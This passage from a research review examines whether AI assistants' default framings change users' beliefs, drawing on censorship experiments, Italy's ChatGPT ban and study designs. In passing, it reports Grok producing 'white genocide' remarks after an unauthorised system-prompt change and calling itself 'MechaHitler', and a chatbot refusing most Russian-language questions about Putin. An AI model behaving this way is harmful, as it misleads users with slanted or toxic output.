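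The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters made little difference. While the quizzes lasted, students in the encouraged group who had activated the software spent 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times site. For over a year after the payments stopped, encouraged students read it for 3.4 minutes a week more than the access-only group, an average that counts students who never activated the software as zero. They read more when there was more censored news. According to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), they spent nine minutes on the site around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, compared with two minutes for the access-only group. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

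Chen and Yang think that students initially lacked interest because they underestimated how much foreign news would add to what they already read. Fear of the authorities does not explain it well, since a $2.50 reward would probably not persuade students to take a serious risk. Ignorance of censorship does not explain it well either, because fewer than 1% of the students were unaware of it. Encouraged students later rated foreign outlets as more informative and more trustworthy, which fits Chen and Yang's explanation. But habit could also have kept them reading, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations.

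### A few minutes of reading a week

By the final survey, students with access and encouragement expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, 0.9 points less than students who had not been reading foreign news. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, or about a fifth lower. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher, from a base of 21.1%. They were no more likely to report joining protests.

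Chen and Yang summarised all the outcomes by ranking every participant from least to most affected by uncensored information. The median student in the group with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, or the 56th according to Lantern's summary of the published version. Near the middle of a bell-shaped distribution, eight percentile points is about 0.2 standard deviations. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes students who never activated the software. Among those who used it, the median persuasion rate across outcomes was 44.8%, compared with 3% to 8% in the most cautious estimates for Fox News.

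This effect is surprisingly large for fifteen minutes of reading a month, which is less than the 22 extra minutes of Fox News that moved Americans' policy views by 0.03 to 0.04 SD. Some of it may have come from other sites. Encouraged students also began reading more Wikipedia, and the researchers could not see which posts they read on Twitter or Facebook because those connections were encrypted.

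The more important reason is probably that the students' usual sources left so much out. Encouraged students correctly answered, on average, 0.9 more of seven questions about events that the domestic media had not reported, but did no better on events that it had. The effects on their views were also larger among students who had known less at the start. A single article can change a reader's beliefs a lot when the reader has seen no other coverage. A student in Beijing may never have heard of the protests, while a Fox News viewer in Ohio had probably heard most of the channel's stories somewhere else, with a different slant.

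The students' new beliefs were not always more accurate. The students became more optimistic about American growth, which made their forecasts less accurate, and slightly too pessimistic about the Shanghai stock market. The New York Times also selects and frames its news, so the experiment compares one selection of news with a much narrower one, rather than a neutral source with a slanted one.

The experiment also can't show how long beliefs last once exposure ends. The students kept their access until just before the final survey, more than a year after the last quiz, and many were still reading. Their beliefs may have depended on this continued reading.

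### What roommates passed on

This experiment could measure whether information spread between students, which most experiments on assistants can't do. Beijing's students live four to a room, and Chen and Yang randomised them individually, so some rooms had more informed students than others. If a roommate had learned of a censored event from foreign news, a student was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The effect was larger for the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Of the students who had neither the treatment nor a treated roommate, 56% answered that question correctly, compared with 78% of those with one treated roommate.

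Chen and Yang describe the average spillover from one roommate to another as small. They estimate that the existing users of the software were far too few, and too concentrated in the same rooms, to inform everyone else. But when they simulated giving every student both access and encouragement, the share who knew about the Panama Papers rose to 98%, with roommates accounting for about half of the increase. Small spillovers matter much more when a large part of a population has information to pass on. Free access without encouragement raised the share by only three points in the simulation.

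These figures measure knowledge. The evidence that roommates also passed on opinions was mixed, so the experiment is no good reason to add a large spillover to estimates of how much an assistant's default changes attitudes. The students also had particular reasons to keep quiet, since some may have thought it risky to spread sensitive news and their roommates did not know what to ask about.

### Would students admit to distrusting the government?

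People surveyed in an authoritarian country can appear loyal when they are only being cautious. If reading foreign news made students bolder, they might have started to admit opinions they had held all along, and their new answers would look like a change of mind.

Chen and Yang checked for dishonesty with a list experiment. They showed half of the students four harmless statements and asked only how many they agreed with. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, "I completely trust the central government of China", and also gave only a number. Nobody could tell from the number which statements a student agreed with, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agreed with the fifth. By this method, 69.7% of students did not completely trust the government. When the researchers asked the students with the short list directly about the fifth statement, the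 figure was 68.9%.

This is only partly reassuring. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the difference, so a few students in every hundred could have been hiding their distrust. The statement is also a mild test, because someone can lack complete trust without being a critic. And the check took place before the students received the software, so it can't show whether the treatment later changed how openly they answered.

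Other outcomes depend less on students' candour. The researchers paid students for accurate economic forecasts, which gave them a reason to report what they believed, and students who renewed their subscriptions spent their own money. These measures moved in the same direction as the survey answers, so a change in candour is unlikely to explain the whole result.

### New textbooks, province by province

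Chen and Yang measured what happens when people escape an official default. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a government replacing one official default with another, which is closer to an assistant's update because the source stays the same and the wording changes.

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high-school politics textbooks with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". The new books added passages on the rule of law as the source of the government's authority, and on elections for village heads and local congresses. The word "election" appears twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. The new books also distinguished "orderly" political participation, under the leadership of the Communist Party, from disorderly participation, and warned that unregulated markets cause waste and instability.

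Each province switched textbooks in a single year, and only for students who were just starting high school. Two students from the same province, one year apart, could therefore spend three years on different books. In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University from 29 provinces. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the gap in answers between year groups in provinces where the books had changed with the gap in provinces where the books had stayed the same.

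Provinces switched when they had trained enough teachers, and richer ones tended to go first, so the timing was not random. But attitudes jumped with the first year group to use the new books and showed almost no trend before that. Most other events in a province, such as an earthquake or a recession, would have affected students a year apart in much the same way.

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organisations did not change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting. The books did not achieve some of the government's other aims. Students' sense of national identity did not change detectably, and their support for protecting the environment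 fell slightly, although the fall could be due to chance. The median persuasion rate across all the outcomes was 8%.

Students might have been repeating answers they had learned for their exams, but their answers did not converge on a "correct" one, as this would predict. The most common rating of trust in local government was 3 out of 5 with both sets of books, but ratings of 4 became nearly 12 percentage points more common with the new ones. The effects on students who had specialised in science were similar to those on other students, apart from a weaker one on views of markets, even though the politics exam mattered much less to them. The possibility that the new books taught students what they ought to say is harder to rule out. Cantoni and colleagues found that cautious students, who should be most careful about this, did not respond differently from the others, but the study did not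 include a list experiment.

Fewer than one in five undergraduates answered the online survey. The researchers later surveyed 347 students who had ignored it, and the effects had the same sign as in the original survey for eight of 12 groups of questions. If the groups were independent, chance alone would produce at least eight matches about one time in five. But the paper's main findings, on governance and markets, were similar in size as well as direction.

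This study is better evidence than the firewall experiment that effects last. In each province the researchers could compare, the first students to use the new books had left school one to three years before the survey, and the effects were no larger among those who had left most recently. But these students were still exposed to state-controlled newspapers and television, which may have reinforced what the books taught them.

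Chinese students had to study the politics textbook for three years and pass an exam on it, yet this changed most of their attitudes by no more than 0.2 standard deviations. An assistant's default framing, which users see occasionally and don't have to study, would presumably have a smaller effect on any one subject, unless users trust the assistant more than the students trusted the textbook.

### Framing on the television news

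The textbooks changed both the facts students learned and how those facts were presented. Pan, Shao and Xu studied framing more directly in *How government-controlled media shifts policy attitudes through framing*. According to an earlier version of their paper, they made videos that closely resembled Chinese state television news and showed them to members of the public. Viewers moved towards the policy positions in the videos for up to 48 hours, and the effect did not depend on their existing views or characteristics. Jinwen Wu, who replicated the main analyses under Xu's supervision, notes that the effects remained even when the government had reversed its position.

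If viewers follow a source when it changes position, an assistant's past default framing may matter less than its current one. But 48 hours is short, and the respondents were already exposed to state news every day. Their response may partly reflect the authority of a familiar format, which a new assistant would not have at first.

Familiarity with a frame can also hide its effect. *Framing Foreign Aid* tested three ways in which the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, presents China's aid to other countries. Among 2,959 Chinese respondents, the frames had no average effect on support for aid, which was already high. The frames may not persuade people, or years of such coverage may have already persuaded them, including those in the control group, so that one more exposure added nothing. A survey experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The effect of switching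 off X's algorithm was hard to interpret for the same reason.

### When people do look elsewhere

People given access to a foreign source may not use it to learn about politics. The East German government let people buy antennas that picked up West German television, and Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found that those who watched it became more supportive of their own regime. Chen and Yang cite this study as a notable exception in the literature. Its title, *Opium for the Masses*, suggests that viewers may have wanted entertainment, and that a population with better entertainment is easier to govern. Similarly, the access-only students in Beijing spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites but read almost no foreign news.

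The East German result shows why the direction of an effect can't be assumed from a source's content. Someone who audited West German news programmes would have predicted the opposite. Similarly, if using an assistant for recipes and homework leaves people less time for the news, an audit of its political answers would miss any effect of that change.

People look for alternatives when they lose something they already value. When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that demand for bypass software rose, and that many people who got it then visited other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time. Chen and Yang saw a similar effect on a small scale in their own experiment. When the authorities blocked The Economist in April 2016, students who noticed the block spent more time reading it.

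Few students missed the foreign news sites, which had been blocked for years, but Instagram's users noticed its block the same day. An assistant's default framing is more like the block on news sites, because someone who reads "heartbeat law" in an answer doesn't lose access to anything and has no reason to wonder what other wording the assistant might have used. A sudden change of tone in an assistant that people use every day might be more like the Instagram block.

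### Two weeks without RT and Sputnik

The European Union banned two Russian state outlets, RT and Sputnik, on 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Other media remained free, so anyone who wanted the Russian government's version of events could look for it elsewhere. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) examines whether people did so, using 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 people in seven European countries.

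The researchers identified users connected to the outlets, meaning people who had interacted with them or with someone who had. They measured how much connected users' tweets changed after the ban relative to other users' tweets, then compared that difference between the EU and countries without a ban. This removes the effects of anything that affected all connected users, such as the shock of the invasion, and anything that affected everyone in the EU, such as the arrival of refugees. Pro-Russia output fell by 21.7% among connected users in the EU.

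Pro-Russia tweets among all EU users fell by 13.6% compared with users outside the EU. That estimate is less secure, because refugees and changes in public mood could have reduced pro-Russia tweets in the EU without a ban. Almost all of the fall came from tweets that never mentioned RT or Sputnik. People who had regularly posted pro-Russia material before the ban posted 14.5% less of it afterwards, rather than replacing the outlets. EU users also wrote less about whatever the two outlets were emphasising each day, which suggests that many had been taking their topics from RT and Sputnik, directly or through others.

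These results all measure what people posted, not what they believed. Someone who thought NATO had provoked the war may have gone on thinking so, but tweeted less because RT no longer supplied new stories. The data also cover only two weeks after the ban, because Britain, one of the comparison countries, introduced its own ban on 18 March. That may be too short a time for people to find other sources or for new suppliers to reach them.

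Still, the ban shows how one supplier's framing can reach people who don't use that supplier. If journalists and campaigners took their wording from an AI assistant in the same way, researchers could detect the effect of a change in its default framing on published text long before they could detect any effect on beliefs.

### What carries over to assistants

The finding most likely to apply to assistants is that people have little demand for alternatives. The students in Beijing knew that their default was censored and could leave it for free, but most stayed. According to Caesmann and colleagues, Simonov and Rao found that readers in Russia who were attracted to government-controlled news sites rarely switched to others. Few people may seek a second opinion on an assistant's answer, even though opening another app takes seconds. The students' response to the newsletters also suggests that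 telling users about alternatives would achieve much less than getting them to try one. Researchers could use the same kind of encouragement with assistants.

But low demand also limits an assistant's influence. Students who did not want political news from the New York Times would probably not ask a chatbot about politics very often either. A government can present its framing to such people through schools and evening television, whereas an assistant mostly reaches people who ask it questions.

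The methods of control differ too. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of this research, describes the political scientist Margaret Roberts's distinction between censorship through fear, friction and flooding. Fear means punishing people for what they say, friction means making information slow or awkward to reach, and flooding means burying it under other material. AI companies can't imprison their users, so censorship through fear does not apply to them. A default answer does create some friction, because users have to make an extra effort to find what it left out.

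The biggest difference is that governments such as China's control nearly all domestic media at once. That is probably why a few minutes of foreign news had such a large effect, and it makes the 44.8% persuasion rate a poor guide to how much assistants persuade people in countries with a free press. Users there have usually heard the other side's case already, so the gap between an assistant's framing and everything else they read is much smaller. That gap could widen if most people came to rely on assistants that all leaned the same way. In countries without a free press, an assistant may add to the existing control, since Waight and colleagues found that state media influence models' answers.

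Dishonest answers are a smaller problem for studies of assistants in democracies, where few people fear punishment for their survey answers. Participants may still want to please the researchers, but a list experiment or a paid forecast would also help with that.

None of this research establishes how a default affects beliefs over decades. Governments practised censorship long before chatbots existed, and economists and political scientists have studied it intensively. Yet according to Talgatova, the field does not yet have a definitive understanding of how information control affects public opinion in the long term, or of why some people resist official narratives better than others. The main obstacle is that a whole population grows up under the same control, so researchers have no comparable group that grew up without it.

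## Bans, launches and model updates as natural experiments

AI assistants are recent enough that researchers can still find people who lost access to one, or whose assistant changed its answers, while other people's assistants stayed the same. Economists and linguists have studied several such events, but they measured computer code, online comments and vocabulary rather than beliefs.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

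People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after its launch, because the country's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes. The dispute had nothing to do with Italian public opinion, and neighbouring countries kept their access. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that researchers could hardly have arranged such an experiment themselves.

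Most of the research concerns programmers, because the code-sharing website GitHub records what they do and when. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half on the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 programmers and finds no overall effect on output, though less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day.

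Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers for four months, using France and Portugal as the comparison. They found that the ban cut productivity by 6.4% and less experienced programmers lost the most. So researchers disagree about whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners, even with a precise date for the ban, unaffected countries for comparison and an automatic record of people's work.

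Some Italians got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the ban's first working day. Tor, a program for anonymous browsing, has unlisted entry points called bridges that are harder to block, and the number of Italians using them rose by about 9% in the first week. Ordinary Tor use did not clearly change, and Kreitmeir and Raschky later called the evidence of circumvention tentative. They also note that two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, remained available.

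No study of how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected beliefs seems to exist, and any effect would have been very hard to detect. If 10% of Italian adults used ChatGPT, a tenth of them would have asked it about politics that month, and losing its answers moved each of those people by 0.17 SD, the effect in Velez and colleagues' social media pilot, then the national average would have moved by 0.0017 SD. Comparing a poll of 2,000 people before the ban with another of the same size during it has a margin of error of about 0.06 SD, more than 30 times as large. The ban was also a removal test, like switching off X's algorithm, so opinions that users had already formed could have persisted.

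### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 affected far more people than the ban, but most countries got access on the same day. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) therefore used the previous year as the comparison in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, and measured the change from the three months before the launch to the three months after it. They then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier.

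The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning users became more liberal by 0.003, and those by conservative-leaning users became more conservative by about the same amount. Comments from both sides also became slightly less hostile.

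Wang and colleagues call the 0.003 shift substantial because it would move the median comment on either side into that side's most extreme 30%. But this implies that a fifth of each side's comments lie within 0.003 of the median, on a scale two points wide, so the change in rank is large mainly because the scores are so close together.

Their explanation is that ChatGPT tends to agree with whatever it is responding to. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved away from their author's usual position and towards that of the post they answered. This reinforced shared views between people on the same side and moderated replies to the other side. The reinforcement outweighed the moderation, so the two sides moved apart, but ChatGPT's polite style made the discussion more civil.

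On this measure, though, a reply can look like an echo just because it stays on topic. Someone who answers a complaint about gas prices by blaming oil companies will probably repeat "gas prices" and score as more conservative. The replies classed as AI-assisted were also longer, which gave them more room for such phrases.

That classification is itself doubtful. It covers the 30% of comments that scored lowest on a detector OpenAI had released by 2019. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though nine of the 12 months of data came before ChatGPT's release.

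The main result could also come from how the researchers sorted authors. They labelled each author liberal or conservative using comments from June to November 2021. Of the four periods, only the control year's "before" period, September to November 2021, falls within those months.

Suppose someone posted four comments that autumn and happened to mention gas prices in two of them. They might be labelled conservative, but their winter comments would probably be closer to neutral, even if their politics had not changed. People labelled liberal would also drift back towards the centre. This drift would not occur in 2022–23, because neither half of that period overlaps with the labelling months. Subtracting the control year's drift would therefore make the two sides appear to move apart after ChatGPT's launch.

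Such an artefact would appear suddenly at the end of November, and it would be largest among people who seldom comment, whose labels depend on very little text. Wang and colleagues found both patterns and attribute them to ChatGPT. They also tried false launch dates, including the date of the 2022 midterm elections and a date one year early, and found no polarisation. These tests do not rule out the artefact, because it would produce no shift at the midterms and a shift towards the centre a year early. Labelling authors only by their comments from June to August 2021 would be a better test.

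The elections might explain the fall in hostility, which the labelling problem does not affect. Americans voted in the midterms on 8 November 2022 and had no national elections in the autumn of 2021, so people may simply have become less hostile after the campaign. Hostility fell most among the most active authors, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT, and it also fell in comments classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments improved the tone of the whole forum, but a post-election calm would produce much the same pattern.

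A group of r/politics users without access to ChatGPT would have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers had no such group. Elections also increase political conversation with AI, and *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the 2024 US result did so outside the United States too. A study that spans an election therefore has to separate the assistant's effect from the effect of the news that led people to consult it.

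Wang and colleagues state that their results concern what people posted, not what they believed. Someone who pastes in a reply from ChatGPT may not hold the opinion it expresses.

### ChatGPT's favourite words

When everyone gets access to an AI assistant at once, researchers can compare topics or words instead of people. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's account of the same topic with articles that did not. After ChatGPT launched, newly created, popular articles that resembled its content lost more readers and edits than the dissimilar ones.

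Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, made a similar comparison between words. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". These words may have spread in writing only because people paste in ChatGPT's text, so the researchers studied speech. The latest version of their paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. For each word, they built a synthetic control, a mix of words that ChatGPT does not overuse, weighted to match the word's trend before the launch. The mix estimates how often people would have said the word without ChatGPT.

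Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's launch, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than the synthetic control predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). Sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts. From mid-2024, "delve" fell below its expected level, as newer models used it less and people learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common.

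The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

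Other studies found similar changes but provide weaker evidence about the cause. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) examined 17 science and technology podcasts. Twenty words associated with AI became more common after 2022, by a weighted average of about 23%, while their synonyms hardly changed. The researchers leave open whether ChatGPT was responsible. According to *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), such words became more common in news writing in 26 languages and less common in eight, but AI may have written some of that text.

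The podcast study is good evidence that an assistant's wording can spread through a population, but not that beliefs change, because choosing "mug" over "cup" doesn't reflect an opinion. Researchers could use the same method to track "heartbeat bill" and "six-week ban" after an assistant switched from one to the other. But opponents of such a law also call it a heartbeat bill, so the researchers would still have to ask people what they think of the law.

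### Events that researchers could use

Grok's answers have changed abruptly several times. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Its unprompted remarks about South Africa lasted only a few hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok's system prompts then appeared on GitHub, which should make later changes easier to date. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes another reversal in July 2025, when xAI removed an instruction that seemed to have encouraged toxic answers.

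The May episode greatly changed the content of Grok's answers, but it probably ended too soon to change many beliefs. It was also conspicuous enough that journalists reported it, so people who never used Grok heard about it. A survey a week later would have mixed the effect of Grok's answers with the effect of the coverage.

School bans last longer. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York City and Los Angeles announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. The Los Angeles ban covered all students, so researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring districts. New York's covered only elementary and middle schools, so researchers could test whether the gap in opinions between its oldest middle-school students and its youngest high-school students changed after the ban. But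 students can still use an assistant at home, and a ban on all generative AI would not show the effect of any particular default.

Outages are sudden and unrelated to users' politics, but they usually last only hours, and even four days may be too short to change opinions. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models, but the study examined their work rather than their opinions.

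Differences in access between countries last for years but are rarely accidental. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, ChatGPT was unavailable in China, Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and some other countries as of 2024. Governments there also control the media, so a comparison with other countries would mostly reflect that control. Researchers would have a better comparison if a company launched an assistant in similar countries on different dates for technical reasons.

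Bilingual people can get different default answers from the same assistant depending on which language they use. Timoneda cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. People's choice of language may reflect their politics, so comparing Russian-language users with English-language users would show little about the chatbot's effect on beliefs. An update that changed the answers in only one language would be more useful, because researchers could compare the two groups before and after it.

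The table rates these events on what a study of beliefs would need.

| Event | Change in content | People exposed | Comparison group | Belief data at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban, 2023 | Large, for four weeks | Probably few who used it for politics | Good: neighbouring countries | No known study |
| ChatGPT's launch, 2022 | Large and lasting | Few at first, then many | Poor: most countries got access together | Needs surveys that also recorded use |
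| Grok, May 2025 | Very large, for hours | Grok's users, and others through the news | Poor: the news reached non-users | Needs a survey already under way |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4.3, 2026 | Large on abortion, mainly for liberals | Grok users who discuss abortion | Fairly good: users of other assistants | Needs a panel that began earlier |
| School bans, 2026 | No use at school, but use at home possible | Many students, in part | Good: nearby districts and older students | Needs repeated student surveys |
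| Outages | Large, for hours | All users at the time | Fair: users of rival assistants | Needs daily surveys |
| Access by country | Large and lasting | Whole countries | Poor: governments also control the media | Possible with international surveys |
| Bilingual users | Large on some subjects | Small groups | Poor, unless only one language changes | Needs surveys in both languages |

The change between Grok's releases is the most promising of these natural experiments for studying defaults, because people kept the same assistant while its answers to one group of users on one subject changed a great deal.

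### How a study of the Grok update would work

If default answers affect beliefs, then once Grok 4.3's answers stopped matching liberal users' views on abortion, those users should have become less supportive of legal abortion, or at least less certain, than similar liberals who didn't use Grok.

Timoneda did not test Grok's consumer app, so researchers would have to establish when users began to see the new answers. Answers saved from the app every week would show the date.

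The survey would have to be a panel, interviewing the same people at least twice before the switch and twice after it. The earlier rounds would show whether the groups were already moving apart. They should also record people's politics, which assistant they use and what they use it for, because an update can change who uses Grok. Liberals who quit Grok because they dislike the new answers should still count as Grok users in the analysis. Otherwise the remaining users would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind.

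The panel should recruit people who already discuss politics with an assistant, because a sample of the general population would contain too few of them. Suppose that abortion attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 25, that each person's scores in successive survey rounds correlate at 0.8, and that Grok's new answers move the people who see them by 4.2 points, or 0.17 SD. If a tenth of liberal Grok users discuss abortion with it, the average for all liberal Grok users moves by 0.42 points. The study would then need about 22,000 of them and as many comparison users to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If half of them discuss abortion with Grok, the average moves by 2.1 points and about 900 people in each group are enough.

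The main question would be how far abortion should be legal, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 100 (legal in all cases). Respondents should also rate their certainty and answer factual questions, such as when in pregnancy most abortions take place. In the social media pilot, beliefs about facts shifted more than overall judgements. Any questions about Grok should come at the end, so that they don't reveal the purpose of the study.

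The best comparison users would be liberals of similar age, religion and education who discuss politics with another assistant. Audits would have to confirm that the other assistant's answers on abortion stayed the same. But Grok is built into X, so many of its users also see X's feed, which could have changed in the same months. A second comparison group, of liberal X users who use Grok only for tasks such as coding, would help detect any effect of the feed. Conservative Grok users provide another check because the answers they received changed less. Caesmann and colleagues used a similar three-way comparison to study the ban on RT and Sputnik.

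The survey should also include placebo topics, on which Grok's answers did not change. If liberal Grok users moved to the right on those topics too, something other than the update was probably affecting them. Gun control would be a poor choice, because Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 adjusts its answers on guns to the views a user has expressed on abortion. The death penalty or import tariffs might work, but Timoneda compared the two releases only on abortion, so researchers would first need to confirm from saved answers that Grok's answers on those topics did not change between releases.

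If liberal Grok users' opinions changed no more than the comparison groups', with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.5 to 1.5 points, that would be evidence against an effect as large as the expected 2.1 points. An interval from −4 to 3 would provide almost no evidence either way. A shift that began before the switch, or that was just as large on tariffs or among people who use Grok only for coding, would be evidence that the update wasn't the cause.

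Like the Italian ban, the update partly tests what happens when exposure ends, so even a precise null result would not rule out a lasting effect of Grok 3's earlier answers.

Researchers can't go back and interview Grok 3's users before the update, so this study is possible only if an existing panel survey happened to include the right questions by then. To study the next update, they would have to start a panel and begin saving answers before knowing which subjects will change.

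## Randomising defaults across accounts and places

The people who run a randomised experiment decide when a default changes and for whom, so they do not depend on an earlier survey having asked the right questions, as a study of the Grok update would. An AI company could keep a random group of users on an old version when it releases a new one. Outsiders could pay randomly chosen people to use one assistant instead of another, or build their own assistant with two defaults. A company could also assign defaults to whole regions, which is the only one of these designs built to capture spillovers.

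### How many people a trial needs

For two equal groups that answer one survey, the usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5% level. The number of people required is then

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)².

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the required sample. Detecting an effect of 0.17 SD, as in the social media pilot, requires about 540 people per group. An effect of 0.034 SD, as in the eight-week trial of hidden arguments, requires about 13,600 per group, and 0.02 SD requires about 39,200.

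An effect of 0.02 SD is worth detecting because it equals one percentage point on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, or two million people in a country with 200 million adults. Ordinary polls would miss it, since a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points and the change between two such polls has a margin of 4.4 points. Polls large enough to detect the shift would still not show what caused it.

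Asking people for their opinions before the trial reduces the number of participants needed. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each participant's view of basic income. Comparing only the final answers of their 2,566 respondents would have given a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.040 SD. Using the earlier answers and other background data reduced it to 0.018 SD, which removed roughly four fifths of the variance, since (0.018 ÷ 0.040)² ≈ 0.2.

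A trial with equally good data would need a fifth as many people, or about 2,700 per group to detect an effect of 0.034 SD and 7,800 to detect one of 0.02 SD. A single earlier survey would reduce the required sample this much only if people's earlier and later answers correlated at about 0.9. With a correlation of 0.7, it would remove only about half the variance.

### Keeping some users on the old version

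A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version when everyone else gets the new one. Suppose xAI had left a random tenth of accounts on Grok 3 when it released Grok 4.3. A few months later, it could have asked liberal users in both groups about abortion. The groups would have been alike in their politics and in how much they used X, so xAI would not have needed to compare them with users of other assistants.

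But a new model usually differs from the old one in much more than framing. It may be faster, more accurate or more pleasant to use, so a holdout measures the combined effect of all these changes. To isolate framing, the company would need a third group that uses the new model, instructed to describe certain subjects as the old one did.

A bigger problem is that people rarely ask political questions. In eight weeks, the 3,160 participants in Velez and colleagues' trial had 202,521 conversations. If about 0.04% of these concerned abortion, that is roughly 80 conversations, involving at most one participant in 40. A default that moved each of those people by 0.17 SD would move the average across all participants by only 0.004 SD, and detecting that would take nearly 900,000 people per group.

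A company can avoid this problem because it knows who asks. If the two versions differ only on abortion, the difference can't affect anyone until they first ask about abortion. The people who ask should therefore be alike in both groups, so the company can limit its survey to them. It would then need about 540 people per group to detect an effect of 0.17 SD, or 13,600 to detect one of 0.034 SD.

Suppose one user in 40 asks about abortion within eight weeks, and one in 20 of those users answers a survey. Getting 13,600 responses per group would then require about 11 million accounts in each. That is feasible for ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU according to the European Commission's list of very large services. The survey should arrive weeks after the conversation and cover many subjects, so that users don't connect it with what they asked.

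The company should also include new accounts, because the X experiment suggests that long-standing users may keep opinions they formed under an earlier default.

### Paying people to switch assistants

Researchers outside an AI company can't change its assistant's default framing, but they can influence who sees it. In an encouragement design, they might pay a random half of participants to use Grok and the other half the same amount to use Claude, though anyone could ignore the encouragement. They would then estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average difference in beliefs between the two assigned groups, regardless of which assistant people actually used.

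Suppose the payments raise the share who mainly use Grok by 30 percentage points, and switching moves opinions by 0.1 SD. The difference between the two halves is only 0.03 SD. Detecting it takes about 17,400 people per group, compared with 1,570 if everyone complied. Doubling the number who switch would cut the required sample to a quarter, so researchers should spend money on getting people to switch. In the Beijing firewall experiment, small paid quizzes worked much better than newsletters, which had little effect. A weekly paid task might work here, but a political task would prompt participants to ask questions they would not otherwise have asked.

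The result would apply to people who will change assistants for a few dollars, and they may have weaker political views than Grok's regular users. Grok and Claude also differ in accuracy, tone and sources, so this design can show that the choice of assistant affects beliefs, but not that framing is the reason.

### One assistant with two defaults

Velez and colleagues showed that outsiders can build an assistant and keep thousands of people using it for three months. To test defaults, researchers could replace the hidden arguments with two ways of answering that a company might realistically release. One version might call a law a "heartbeat law" and give supporters' reasons first, while the other calls it a "six-week ban" and gives opponents' reasons first. Both would be accurate, and neither would raise the subject unprompted.

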